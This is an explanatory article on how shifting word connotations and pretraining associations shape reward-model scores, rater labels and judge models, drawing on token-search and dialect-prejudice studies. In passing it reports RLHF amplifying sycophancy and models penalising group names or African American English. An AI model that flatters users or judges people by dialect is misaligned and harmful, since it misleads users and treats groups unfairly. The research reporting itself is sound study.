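# How Changing Word Associations Affect Reward Models, Raters and Judge Models

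## How word associations reach a reward model

A reward model is a language model that developers have retrained to give an answer a single score, meant to estimate how much people would like it. Developers use the score to train assistants such as chatbots, so whatever raises or lowers it also affects how those assistants write. One influence on the score is connotation, which is what a word suggests beyond its literal meaning, such as approval, contempt, youth or membership of a group. For example, "strong-willed" and "pig-headed" both describe a stubborn person, but only "strong-willed" is a compliment. Connotations differ between groups of people and change over the years, so a score that reflects people's reactions at one date may not match their later reactions.

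### From web text to a score

Training begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict very large amounts of text, much of it from the web. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The result is a base model, which can continue almost any text but has not yet been trained to favor the continuations people want.

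To build a reward model, developers first collect preference pairs. A rater sees two answers to one prompt and marks the better one. According to *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), developers usually write guidelines about qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and crowdworkers interpret them. The developers then retrain a language model on the labelled pairs so that it learns to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. The resulting reward model scores answers written by the assistant, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some developers train the assistant directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model, but Christian and colleagues point out that those methods capture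 equivalent preferences from the data. The raters' reactions to words therefore influence the assistant under both methods.

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers also use judge models, which are language models prompted to score or compare answers in place of a rater. Developers can use the verdicts to rank finished systems or to provide labels for another round of training.

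### Three ways in for connotation

A model that learns to predict text also learns which words tend to appear near praise and which near abuse. A reward model starts as a language model, so it has those associations before it is trained on raters' labels. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that reward models built on different base models rank value-laden words differently, and that more preference data reduced the differences but often did not eliminate them. They did not compare models over time, but their findings are still relevant to changing associations because a base model's training text ends at some date and reflects the associations of the people who wrote it.

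Raters bring their own associations to the answers they judge. Their judgements vary with instructions, culture, expertise, fatigue, demographics and the design of the labelling page, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). An ordinary preference label records only which answer won. If a rater rejects an answer because one word sounded condescending, the label looks the same as if the answer had contained a factual mistake, and the reward model has to learn the difference from many other pairs. Raters also tend to favour familiar wording. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites earlier work by Zhang and colleagues in which raters tended to favour answers to which a base model assigns higher probability, even between answers matched on correctness. A reward model that estimated those preferences perfectly would have the same bias,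 so better fitting would not remove it.

Researchers have documented the biases of judge models fairly well. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) lists preferences for one answer position regardless of content, for longer answers and for the judge's own writing. Some of the apparent self-preference is a preference for text that the judge can easily predict, whoever wrote it. Predictability depends on the judge's training text, so a judge would presumably assign low probability to a word used in a sense that became common only after that text was written. This alone might lower an answer's score. That is a conjecture, because the findings listed in the paper concern judges at one moment and don't cover words whose associations are changing.

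### Connotation drift

Connotation drift is a change over time in what a word suggests to a particular group of people. A word's connotation can become negative for one group while staying positive for another. Linguists call a change for the worse pejoration and a change for the better amelioration.

"Woke" is one of the better-documented cases of a word's connotation changing within a few years. Schroeter (2025), in *Political correctness gone woke in polarised society*, traces American references to "staying woke", meaning staying alert to racism, back to 1938. The word became prominent with the Black Lives Matter movement, especially after the 2014 protests in Ferguson, and conservatives then began using it derisively. The Oxford English Dictionary added an entry in June 2017 and now labels the word "often derogatory". Bleich, AlZubaidy and colleagues (2025), in *The politics of language*,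 tracked the change in American media, on Twitter and in Google searches from 2010 to 2022. Schroeter's own corpus contains 2,587 articles from five British newspapers, published over a single year from October 2021. The conservative papers derided what they called woke, while the left-liberal ones mostly distanced themselves from that derogatory use. Many people who knew the word in 2014 would have read a sentence calling a charity "woke" as praise, but by 2022 a good share of readers would have read it as an insult.

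"Wicked" moved in the opposite direction, from "evil" to "excellent", at least for some speakers. *Language change is wicked* (Sandow, Bailey and Braber, 2023) cites the Oxford English Dictionary, which dates the sense "evil" to around 1275 and the sense "excellent" to 1920 in the United States and 1977 in Britain. In interviews in Cornwall in 2017–18, 80 people named someone or something wicked and explained why, which revealed the sense they had in mind without asking for a definition. The "good" sense made up 9 of 80 answers from people over 40 and 28 of 80 from people under 30. These figures compare age groups at one moment, but linguists often use such comparisons as a stand-in for change over time, and the dictionary dates support that reading here.

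Drift may also stall or reverse. In the Cornish data, women over 40 used the "good" sense of "wicked" more than men of that age did (15% of answers against 7.5%), but women under 30 used it much less than their male peers (25% against 45%). Sandow and colleagues suspect that young women may be returning to the older sense. In a second experiment, in 2022, 100 people in England rated short social media posts that were identical except for one word. Across all participants, ratings did not differ significantly between "wicked" and "good", but older men rated the writer who used "wicked" higher on traits such as "educated" and "friendly". Both samples were small, but the second experiment illustrates how an average difference near zero across a rater pool can hide a clear reaction in one group.

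### Measuring drift with word vectors

Dictionaries date a new sense of a word but do not show how far it has displaced the old one. Researchers estimate this with word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers, typically a few hundred, that summarises which other words appear near a given word, so words used in similar contexts get similar vectors. In *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) trained a separate set of vectors on each decade of text, using the four words on either side of each occurrence. Training leaves the orientation of each set arbitrary, so they rotated each decade's set as a whole to fit the next decade's as closely as possible. The rotation does not change the angles between words within a decade. The angle between a word's 1900s vector and its 1990s vector then measures how far the word has moved,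 and the words nearest it in each decade show the direction. "Awful", for instance, moved away from "majestic" and towards "disgusting".

Distance alone does not show whether a word is positive or negative. In *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora*, Hamilton, Clark and colleagues (2016) started with ten positive and ten negative words, such as "lovely" and "horrible", whose sentiment had stayed stable for 150 years. For each decade, they linked every word to its nearest neighbours and ran random walks along the links from each set. A word's score is the probability of reaching it from the positive set, divided by the sum of the probabilities from both sets. Between 1850–1880 and 1970–2000, more than 5% of clearly positive or negative words switched to the opposite sentiment. "Lean" came to suggest fitness instead of weakness, while "pathetic", once close to "passionate",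 came to suggest inadequacy.

Newer methods use a language model to compute a vector for each occurrence of a word in its sentence. Oda, Takamura and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features*, translated such vectors into 65 features, such as "pleasant" and "harm", that people had rated for several hundred words. Of 8,570 words, "terrific" improved most between the 1910s and the 2000s. "Brilliant" hardly moved, because it had acquired its sense of "splendid" in the eighteenth century. They also report that about three quarters of words moved in a negative direction and about half in a positive one. This difference does not by itself show that words became more negative overall, because the negative score takes the largest change among seven features and the positive score the largest among two, and the largest of seven will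 exceed zero more often by chance.

All these methods can mistake a change in the text collection for a change in the language. The best method in the study by Hamilton and colleagues ranked the ten words that changed most over the twentieth century, but three had not clearly shifted in meaning, and "romance" was on the list because some fiction books carried advertisements on their covers. A method that looks only at neighbouring words could also miss a real difference in attitude. Schroeter found that the words around "woke" hardly differed between left and right newspapers, although the attitudes plainly did. There is also no dependable rule for which words will drift next. The survey *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018) regarded the proposed "laws" of semantic change as unsettled. Finally, the historical studies track change by decade, with some 20 million words of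 text per decade in the smaller collections, but developers replace reward models far more often than once a decade.

### What else can change a score

If answers containing a certain word scored lower in June than in January, the word's connotations may have changed, but over only five months that is probably not the most likely explanation.

The tilt may be a fixed bias, such as a judge model's preference for longer answers. A fixed bias was already there in January, so it cannot produce a change by itself. It can look like a change, though, if the answers have changed. For example, if answers containing the word have become shorter, a constant preference for length would lower their scores. Scoring the same stored answers at both dates rules this out.

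Labels can also change because different people are rating. Hamilton, Clark and colleagues found that in Reddit comments from 2014, "soft" was a positive word in a forum devoted to women's perspectives and a negative one in a sports forum. If a company hired its January raters from the first forum and its June raters from the second, the labels for "soft" would flip even though no one had changed their mind. To rule this out, the developer has to bring back the same raters, or at least compare ratings within each group.

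A change of model version is easier to check if the developer has kept the old version. If the January and June versions of a judge model disagree when given the same answers and instructions, that disagreement can occur even if neither the public nor the raters have changed.

If comparable people read the same answers under the same instructions at a later date and choose differently, drift in word associations remains a possible explanation. A reward model with fixed weights keeps giving the same answer the same score even as language changes, so drift appears as growing disagreement between the model and current readers. Drift affects the scores only when developers train a new model on new labels or newer text.

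### How a small preference becomes a large change in wording

The formula that links raters' choices to scores is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each answer has a hidden strength and that observed choices are a noisy reflection of it. In the form that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes as standard for reward models, answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, and

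P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding the same amount to both doesn't change the probability. For the same reason, comparing raw scores from different reward models means little.

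A second formula describes what training towards the scores does to the assistant, which researchers call the policy. For a prompt x and an answer y,

tuned probability of y given x ∝ base probability of y given x × exp(β × r(x, y)).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", with the probabilities rescaled to add up to one. "Base" is the model that tuning starts from. In the version that Christian and colleagues use in their work on pretraining, the formula is the exact solution to maximising reward minus a penalty, weighted by 1/β, for departing from the base probabilities. A larger β weakens the penalty, so the reward has more influence on the tuned model. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) uses τ for 1/β, so a larger τ there means the reward has less influence.

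Suppose an assistant can phrase something in two ways and uses wording A in 10% of its answers. Raters prefer A 52% of the time, so they are nearly indifferent. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap is the logarithm of 0.52/0.48, or about 0.08. With β = 10, training multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.8), or about 2.2. The odds rise from 1:9 to roughly 1:4, so A now appears in about 20% of answers.

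Now let the connotation of A sour slightly, so that raters prefer it 48% of the time. The gap becomes −0.08, and the same training from the same starting point cuts A to about 5%. A swing of four percentage points among raters has made a fourfold difference in how often the assistant uses the wording. The result depends heavily on β:

| Raters preferring A | Share of A after training, β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 50 |
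|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 10.7% | 20% | 86% |
| 50% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 48% | 9.3% | 5% | 0.2% |

This can happen even if only some raters change. If one rater in five comes to choose A 60% of the time and the other four remain indifferent, the pool prefers A 52% of the time. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes the same process in general terms, from a shift in raters' preferences to a change in the fitted reward and then in the relative odds of two answers. Collecting more labels averages out independent errors with a mean of zero, but not a shift that many raters share. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) reaches a compatible result for a different bias, raters' tendency to reward answers that agree with the user. In its idealised analysis, the sign of the raters' bias determines the direction in which training moves the model.

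The example assumes a choice between only two wordings and a reward model that fits the raters exactly. Real answers differ in hundreds of ways, and a reward model's ordinary errors could easily hide a gap of 0.08. A 52% preference is two standard errors from an even split only after about 2,500 comparisons of the same two wordings, and few pairs in a preference dataset are likely to get that many. Associations left over from pretraining could also outweigh so small a signal, in either direction. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* leaves the size of the effect in working RLHF systems to be measured.

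## Love and freedom: reward models built on different base models

A reward model will score any answer, even a single word, so researchers can check directly which words it favours. In 2025 Christian and colleagues did this for ten reward models and found large differences between them. In 2026 Christian and colleagues traced some of those differences to the base models. Both studies compare models at a single point in time. Other researchers have varied the date of the pretraining text, but the experiments described below did not train a reward model, so the connection to drift is inferred, not directly tested.

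### Scoring every one-word answer

Exhaustive token search, the method of the 2025 study, has four steps:

1. Choose a prompt that invites a very short answer and makes clear what counts as a good one. The main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"
2. Give the reward model that prompt with a single token as the whole answer, and record the score.
3. Do the same for every other token in the model's vocabulary.
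4. Sort the tokens by score.

Reward models built on Gemma, Google's family of openly released models, have a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, and those built on Meta's Llama 3 have about 128,000. The tokens include English words, word fragments, text in other languages, emoji and bits of computer code. The search scores every token, so the top and bottom of the list are exact. But searching everything is only practical for one-token answers, because a Gemma vocabulary allows about 65 billion two-token answers. For longer answers, Christian and colleagues used an algorithm that starts from an arbitrary string and keeps swapping tokens to push the score up or down. In a small Gemma-based model it found similar top-scoring answers, including "LIFE" and "LOVE", but it isn't guaranteed to find the best one.

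The ten models came from RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models. Nine were in its top twenty in January 2025, and the tenth was the highest-ranked model with only 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Four are built on Gemma 2 and six on a version of Llama 3.

The same developer trained two of the models on the same preference data. In the one built on Gemma, "love" in several spellings filled most of the top places, followed closely by "felicity", "wonder" and "hope". In the one built on Llama, "freedom" came first, "love" was slightly lower, and "opportunity" and "discovery" were also near the top. The lowest-scoring items differed even more. They were mainly slurs, profanity and words for violence in the Gemma-based model, and mainly fragments of code in the Llama-based model. The 2025 study suggested that one model showed stronger traces of training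 to avoid harm and the other of training to be helpful. But if the preference data were the same, the base models are at least as good an explanation.

Across all ten models, the evidence for an effect of the base model was weaker than this pair suggests. Whether two models shared a base explained about a quarter of the variation in how similar their rankings were, but closeness on the RewardBench leaderboard predicted similarity much better. When the analysis also included leaderboard position, developer and size, the base model's contribution was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. These factors are hard to separate with ten models, because the three highest on the leaderboard were all built on the largest Gemma.

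The writer John Koenig coined "sonder" in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. In the small Gemma-based model, the two tokens for "sonder", with and without a leading space, ranked eighth and ninth. A strongly positive connotation acquired within about a decade can't be the whole explanation, because "sonder" was also among the few tokens that scored highly as the *worst* thing ever, together with evasive answers such as "depends". The same letters also occur in German "besonders" ("especially"), and "sonder" is Afrikaans for "without", but a token search does not show which of these uses produced the score.

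### Common words tend to score higher

An answer's score should depend little on how common its words are. Christian and colleagues tested whether more frequent words received higher scores, using word frequencies from a large collection of British English. Because positive words are more common in English than negative ones, they repeated the test while holding sentiment constant. The table shows how many of the ten models gave frequent words significantly higher scores.

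| Prompt asks for | Before controlling for sentiment | After controlling for sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| the best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| the greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| the worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

For the "best" prompt, most of the apparent frequency effect disappears when sentiment is held constant. Much more of it remains for "worst", which makes sense because negative words are good answers to that prompt but are less common, and this would partly hide any advantage for frequent words. The count was two models for "best" and five for "greatest", although the two words mean nearly the same thing here, so the exact counts deserve little weight.

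Christian and colleagues compare this to the mere-exposure effect in psychology, in which people come to like things they have met often. They suspect that the preference comes from the base model, which has learned to give common words high probability. If so, a word that becomes more common could score higher in reward models built on newer text, even if people like it no better than before. They did not test this, and such a frequency effect would be easy to mistake for a change in connotation.

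They also found that scores separated positive words from each other more finely than negative ones in eight of the ten models for the "greatest" prompt and nine for "best". For "worst", five models showed the reverse. This may be partly because raters are rarely asked to pick the worse of two answers. If the pattern carries over to full answers, a change from "excellent" to "good" would lower the score more than a change from "bad" to "terrible".

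### Names of social groups

To compare the models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website that shows visitors two items from Wikipedia (things, people or concepts) and asks which they rank higher. The data contained about 1.8 million comparisons of 7,530 items by 12,515 users. They then had each reward model score the same items as answers to a question asking for the single greatest thing, person or concept ever.

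The models' rankings correlated modestly with the human ranking (0.29 on average) and with each other (0.55), where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. "Universe" ranked first among the voters but 320th on average among the models. "Human sexual activity" ranked 45th among the voters and 5,913th among the models. "Black people" ranked about 202nd among the voters and 6,591st on average among the models, close to the bottom of the list.

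The token search gave similar results. "Blacks" was among the lowest-scoring tokens in the small Gemma-based model, and "homosexuals" was second from last in the Llama-based model from the same developer. "Jews" appeared in the lowest-scoring longer answers both for the greatest thing ever and for the worst. Low scores on both prompts fit better with a penalty for mentioning the group at all than with hostility alone, since hostility would probably make the group's name score well as an answer about the worst thing.

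Christian and colleagues offer an explanation along these lines. Datasets meant to teach harmlessness contain many abusive answers, which raters reject, and group names are common in them. A reward model could then learn to lower the score whenever such a name appears, even in a harmless answer. Researchers have found the same mistake in hate-speech detectors. It is a plausible account, but the developers documented their training data too poorly for anyone to confirm it. It would also mean that a word can acquire a bad score from the company it keeps in a preference dataset, without any change in how people feel about the word. (A penalty for naming a group is a separate matter from a penalty for writing in its dialect.)

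The voters are a weak standard of comparison. They were volunteers on one website, and no information about individual users is available, so it is unknown how Black voters ranked "Black people" or whether some countries dominated the results. Users could add items at any time, so some items had thousands of comparisons and others had six. Voters also saw pictures and could ask for more context, while the models had only a name. The voters' question, "Which do you rank higher?", was also looser than the models' question. Random noise probably doesn't explain a gap of more than 6,000 places, but part of the gap could come from the unusual group of voters or the difference between the questions.

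### Agency and communion

The contrast between "freedom" and "love" came from one pair of models and one prompt. For the 2026 study, Christian and colleagues wrote 54 prompts to test whether the contrast held more widely. Half asked for something good and half for something bad. Each half combined three adjectives, such as "best" and "greatest", with three endings, such as "ever" and "of all time", and three ways of asking for a one-word answer.

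The researchers grouped the answers using two ideas from psychology. Agency covers the pursuit of individual goals, with words such as "success", "skills" and "capability". Communion covers relationships with others, with words such as "love", "friends" and "family". Psychologists had published and validated a dictionary for both, but it lists word stems. Completing the stems automatically would have turned "win" into "winter", so the researchers completed them by hand, which gave 963 words, 162 of them nouns. They used the nouns for the main comparison and recorded the median rank of each category in every model.

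For positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. For negative prompts, the pattern reversed. A model that simply gave high scores to words like "love" would not show this reversal, because it would rank them high for both kinds of prompt.

The effect sizes, measured as Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the values), were between 0.40 and 0.43, which psychologists usually call small to medium. If the ranks followed a normal distribution, a value picked at random from the higher group would exceed one from the lower group about 61% of the time. The two families therefore overlap a good deal. The difference was clearer at the top of the list, which matters most when developers train an assistant towards high scores. In the Gemma-based models, an average of five of the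 ten highest-scoring tokens were communion words and none were agency words. Even the Llama-based "freedom" models had more words about relationships than about individual achievement in their top ten, with averages of 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

A second dictionary, covering five moral themes, gave less consistent results. For positive prompts, Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care words clearly reversed when the prompt was negative. Words about authority, loyalty and sanctity showed the same difference between families whether the prompt asked for the best or the worst thing. For those words, the difference may reflect general familiarity more than values.

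### The same split before reward training

If reward models inherit these leanings, the models they start from should already have them. Christian and colleagues compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.2 3B (3 billion) gave to 82 agency and communion nouns found in both models' vocabularies. For positive prompts, the Llama model ranked agency nouns higher and the Gemma model ranked communion nouns higher. The pattern reversed for negative prompts. This split appeared in both the base models and the instruction-tuned versions, which developers had trained to follow requests. Since raters had not yet labelled anything for the base models, the leaning must have begun in pretraining.

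They then expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. The derivation starts from the formula in the previous section for what training towards a reward does to a model. Write π₁ for the model before training, π₂ for the model afterwards, and Z(x) for the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one:

π₂(y|x) = π₁(y|x) × exp(β × r(x, y)) / Z(x).

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

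r(x, y) = (1/β) × log[π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)] + (1/β) × log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, and β only changes the scale, so neither affects how the answers rank. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, called the implicit reward, therefore ranks answers exactly as the reward would. The formula works even if neither model was trained from the other, as long as both give some probability to the same answers. One can thus work out what reward would turn Gemma into Llama and sort every shared token by it.

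The plain log-ratio runs into trouble with tokens that neither model would ever produce. Suppose Gemma gives a scrap of code a probability of one in a trillion and Llama gives it one in a billion. The ratio is 1,000 and its natural logarithm is about 6.9. Now suppose that Gemma answers "Freedom" 20% of the time and Llama 60%. The ratio is 3 and the logarithm only about 1.1, so the scrap of code would rank far above the word that users actually see. To prevent this, the researchers multiplied the log-ratio by the average of the two probabilities:

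score = ½(p + q) × (log q − log p),

where p is the token's probability in the first model and q its probability in the second. In the example, "Freedom" now scores about 0.44 and the code almost exactly zero.

They tested the score on a difference they had created. They trained a copy of Gemma to answer with one of ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty", and then compared eight ways of measuring the change. The weighted score was one of the measures that ranked all ten words at the top. Conveniently, swapping the two models only reverses its list.

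For the "greatest thing" prompt, "Freedom" came first among 85,517 shared tokens in the comparison from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.2 3B. "Love" came second from last, just above a piece of formatting code. The researchers repeated the comparison for all 21 pairings of Gemma 2 models with Llama 3 models of up to 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" scored above "Love" every time, and the gap generally grew with model size, so the result is unlikely to be an accident of one small model. Because of the weighting, the extremes of the list mostly reflect the few answers each model gives most often, so the 21 comparisons provide little evidence about thousands of rarer words. The comparison of the 82 nouns is better evidence that the difference extends beyond these two words.

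*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the same order of events with a different method. It looked for patterns inside language models that correspond to moral themes and found that they were already present after pretraining. Later training strengthened or compressed the patterns but did not create them.

### Training on identical preference data

Reward models on a leaderboard differ in many ways, so Christian and colleagues also trained their own. They started from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B and trained both on the same preference pairs with the same settings. One set of runs used about 77,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset. Others used 13,000, 27,000, 53,000 or 106,000 pairs from the Unified Feedback dataset. The researchers saved each model every 1,000 training steps and repeated the token search to track how the preferences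 changed.

In the Skywork runs, the gap was widest at the start. It narrowed as the models learned from the preference pairs, then levelled off after about a third of the training without closing. The words that moved most were those that initially set the two families apart. In the Gemma-based model, "choice" rose while "neighbors" and "volunteers" fell. In the Llama-based model, "families" and "marriages" rose while "accuracy" fell. Training on the preference data moved both models towards a common position, but neither reached it.

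The gap shrank as the number of pairs grew, and roughly 100,000 pairs were needed to mitigate it. The choice of dataset made little difference. "Sonder" again ranked highly in the Gemma-based model, where its two tokens held the top two places after the first 1,000 steps and were third and fourth at the end. It was not among the Llama-based model's top five words, although Llama's smaller vocabulary may not contain it as a single token. Its high rank so early in training suggests that the base model influenced its score more than the raters did.

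Two results suggest that 100,000 pairs is not a general threshold. In an exploratory run, a reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its gap with the other two models remained after training on about 100,000 pairs. In the Skywork run, the gap did not narrow and may have widened.

The other exception is a pair of existing reward models, built on Gemma and Llama, that still differed strikingly after training on more than 630,000 preference pairs. Their developers had added a regulariser, an extra training term that preserved the model's ability to generate text, and it may also have preserved the base model's associations. Christian and colleagues did not train matching models without the regulariser, so its contribution is unknown. These differences show that the base model can still matter after training on a large preference dataset.

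These runs may not fully isolate the effect of pretraining. They used identical preference data and settings, but the starting models differed in size and instruction tuning. The split in the base models' probabilities ties the effect to pretraining. Together, the runs and this split make a good case for inheritance, at least for these word lists and for reward models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. The case is weaker for the much larger preference datasets that a leading company might collect, since the study did not train on any.

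### Does the date of the text matter?

Inheriting word associations from a base model matters for drift only if those associations depend on when the base model's training text was written. If they do, two reward models trained on the same labels could score a word differently because one was built on a base model trained on older text.

The work on Gemma and Llama does not test that dependence. Google and Meta chose different text, filtered it and split it into tokens differently, and used different model designs. The date of the text is one of the least likely explanations for "love" and "freedom", because both companies published descriptions of these model families in the summer of 2024 and their training text probably ended at similar times. A proper test would keep the sources, filters and training recipe the same, change only the date, and train reward models on identical pairs.

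Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment closest to the pretraining half of that test in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained four models of 1.5 billion parameters on versions of the same web collection ending in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then finetuned each model (trained it further on a specific task) with examples from different years. The five tasks used news, tweets and scientific papers. Models did worse when their pretraining text was older or newer than the test material, and finetuning on examples from the same year as the test material did not remove this disadvantage.

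The loss was fairly small. The measured drop in performance per year of mismatch averaged 0.41 for pretraining text and 2.84 for finetuning data, about seven times as much. For identifying political affiliation from tweets, which probably depends on connotation more than the other tasks, the figures were 0.28 and 4.93. If reward models behave similarly, a one-year difference in the age of the preference labels would matter far more than the same difference in the pretraining text. However, these figures measure task performance rather than reward scores, and a developer may keep using an old base model long after collecting new labels.

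Even this experiment changed more than the language. Longpre and colleagues report that later versions of the collection had lower measured text quality, slightly less toxic language and more positive sentiment. Some of these differences may reflect which websites existed or which pages the crawler collected. The effect of the pretraining date almost vanished in models with 20 million parameters, so results from very small models may understate it.

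Two earlier studies also compared training text from different periods. *Mind the Gap* (2021) trained models on sets of the same size and tested how well they predicted articles from 2018 and 2019, up to two years after the older set ended. *No News is Good News* (2021) trained models on web text from 2013, 2016 and 2020 and tested them on news from 2011, and the models trained on newer text did worse. Both studies measured how well a model predicts text, which depends on new names and events as well as on changes in what words suggest.

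The clearest evidence about the meanings of individual words comes from Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*. They used the same recipe to train small models from scratch on five slices of books published between 1750 and 1940, each with 10 million tokens. "Station" in a sentence about a railway was much less surprising to the model trained on text from 1820 to 1850, when railways were spreading, than to the model trained on earlier text. "Cholera" became less likely in a sentence about diseased pigs. It was about the twelfth most likely completion in the earliest model and outside the top hundred in the latest, although its rank rose and fell in the models in between. By 1910 the word mostly meant a specific human disease.

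Fittschen and colleagues also took a modern Llama 3 model and trained it further on each slice. After it was trained on text from 1750 to 1820, its most likely completion of a sentence about a towed car was still "pound", a use that the Oxford English Dictionary dates to 1970. The model trained only on the old text did not have "pound" among its hundred most likely completions. The modern sense survived the later training, much as some of Gemma's and Llama's leanings survived preference training. The words in this experiment changed in meaning more than in approval, and 10 million tokens is very little text. Still, the experiment is good evidence that the date of the text can change what a model associates with a word.

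In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining Llama 3 models separately on text from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. They then used the same conversations, chosen to avoid any particular period or moral view, to teach every version to follow instructions, and had the models stand in for human raters of each century. In principle this is close to what a study of drift needs, because the models can supply preferences as well as text. But every version began as a modern model, so later associations could remain, as they did with "pound". The sources also changed from century to century, so a difference between two of the models could reflect the kind of document rather than the values of the time.

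Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, avoided the modern starting point by training a model with 13 billion parameters on English text from before 1931. They also trained a "modern twin" on recent web text, with the same design and amount of computation. The model page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, offers the twin for controlled comparisons, but the two models differ in more than the date of their text. The old text comes from scanned pages full of transcription errors, and in a separate test, training on text with such errors gave only about 30% of the benefit of training on clean copies. The old text also includes books, patents and court cases, which cover different subjects from the web. Some later text also got into the older model's training data, since that model knew about the United Nations.

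Levine and colleagues then tried to improve the old model's answers by training it on preferences from a current model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, acting as judge. The judge's average rating of how well the model followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, but the researchers concede that the judge's verdicts pulled the model towards modern habits. An earlier, smaller version wrote in listicles after this training. The experiment shows that present-day preferences can change the style of a model pretrained on text almost a century old, though it did not measure connotation.

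A better test may already be feasible. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes ChronoGPT, a series of models, one for each year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text available by its date. That period includes the years when "woke" went from praise to insult for many American readers. Researchers could build reward models on the 2012 and 2022 versions, train both on the same preference pairs, and compare their scores for sentences that differ only in that word. They would first have to remove every pair containing "woke", or the labels would teach both models the raters' current reaction. They would also need control words with stable connotations, since web text changed over those ten years. If the gap between the two models were no larger for "woke" than for the control words, that would be good evidence that the date of the pretraining text matters little to a reward model, at least for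 this word and at this model size.

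## African American English in reward models

African American English is the variety of English associated with many Black Americans. It has its own grammar. "He be working", for example, describes something he does regularly, and "ain't nobody" has two negatives where mainstream American English would have one. Many listeners look down on the dialect, so it carries associations unrelated to what the speaker means. Researchers can therefore change a text's dialect, keep its meaning, and check whether a model scores it differently. The studies below show how much a score can depend on dialect, but none of them tracks how that dependence changes over time.

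### Covert prejudice in language models

The paired-text design comes from an experiment in sociolinguistics called the matched guise. People hear the same message in two dialects and rate the speaker, so a difference in the ratings reflects their attitude to the dialects. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, adapted the experiment for language models. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English, which annotators had rewritten in mainstream English, and placed each version in prompts such as "A person who says '…' tends to be". They then compared the probabilities of possible next words. For a trait t, the score is

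q(t) = average over all pairs of log [P(t after the dialect version) / P(t after the mainstream version)].

A positive score means the model associates the trait more with African American English. If "lazy" had a probability of 0.2% after the African American English version of a tweet and 0.1% after the mainstream version, that pair would contribute log 2, or about 0.69. The researchers also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects, since people who speak differently often write about different things, and found similar results.

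Across 12 versions of five models, the traits associated with African American English were mostly insulting. For GPT-4, the top five were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named Black people instead, the top five were all compliments, including "intelligent" and "brilliant". Hofmann and colleagues call the prejudice against the dialect covert and the associations with the named group overt. The covert prejudice also affected hypothetical decisions. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a statement by the defendant, the models preferred conviction in 68.7% of cases for dialect speakers and 62.1% for speakers of mainstream English.

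The covert stereotypes most resembled those that American students reported in 1933, and the resemblance weakened with each later survey, up to 2012. The 1933 stereotypes were also the most negative, so any strongly negative list of traits would resemble them most. The resemblance therefore does not by itself show that models preserve very old associations. The web text used in pretraining also contains recent sources of contempt, such as parodies of the dialect.

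Training on human feedback seemed to change only the overt associations. Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which was trained on human feedback, and rated each model's top adjectives from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). The average rose from −0.22 to 1.05 when the prompt named the group, but just from −1.15 to −1.03 when only the dialect differed.

Those two models may differ in other ways, so Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B on preference data themselves and measured the associations before and after. Covert associations kept their general pattern under every training method. Llama 3 associated both very favourable and very unfavourable traits with African American English, and neutral ones with mainstream English. The training adjusted only a small set of added weights, so heavier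 training might change the associations more. Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3, which was trained for much longer, showed a different pattern and associated most traits of every kind more with mainstream English.

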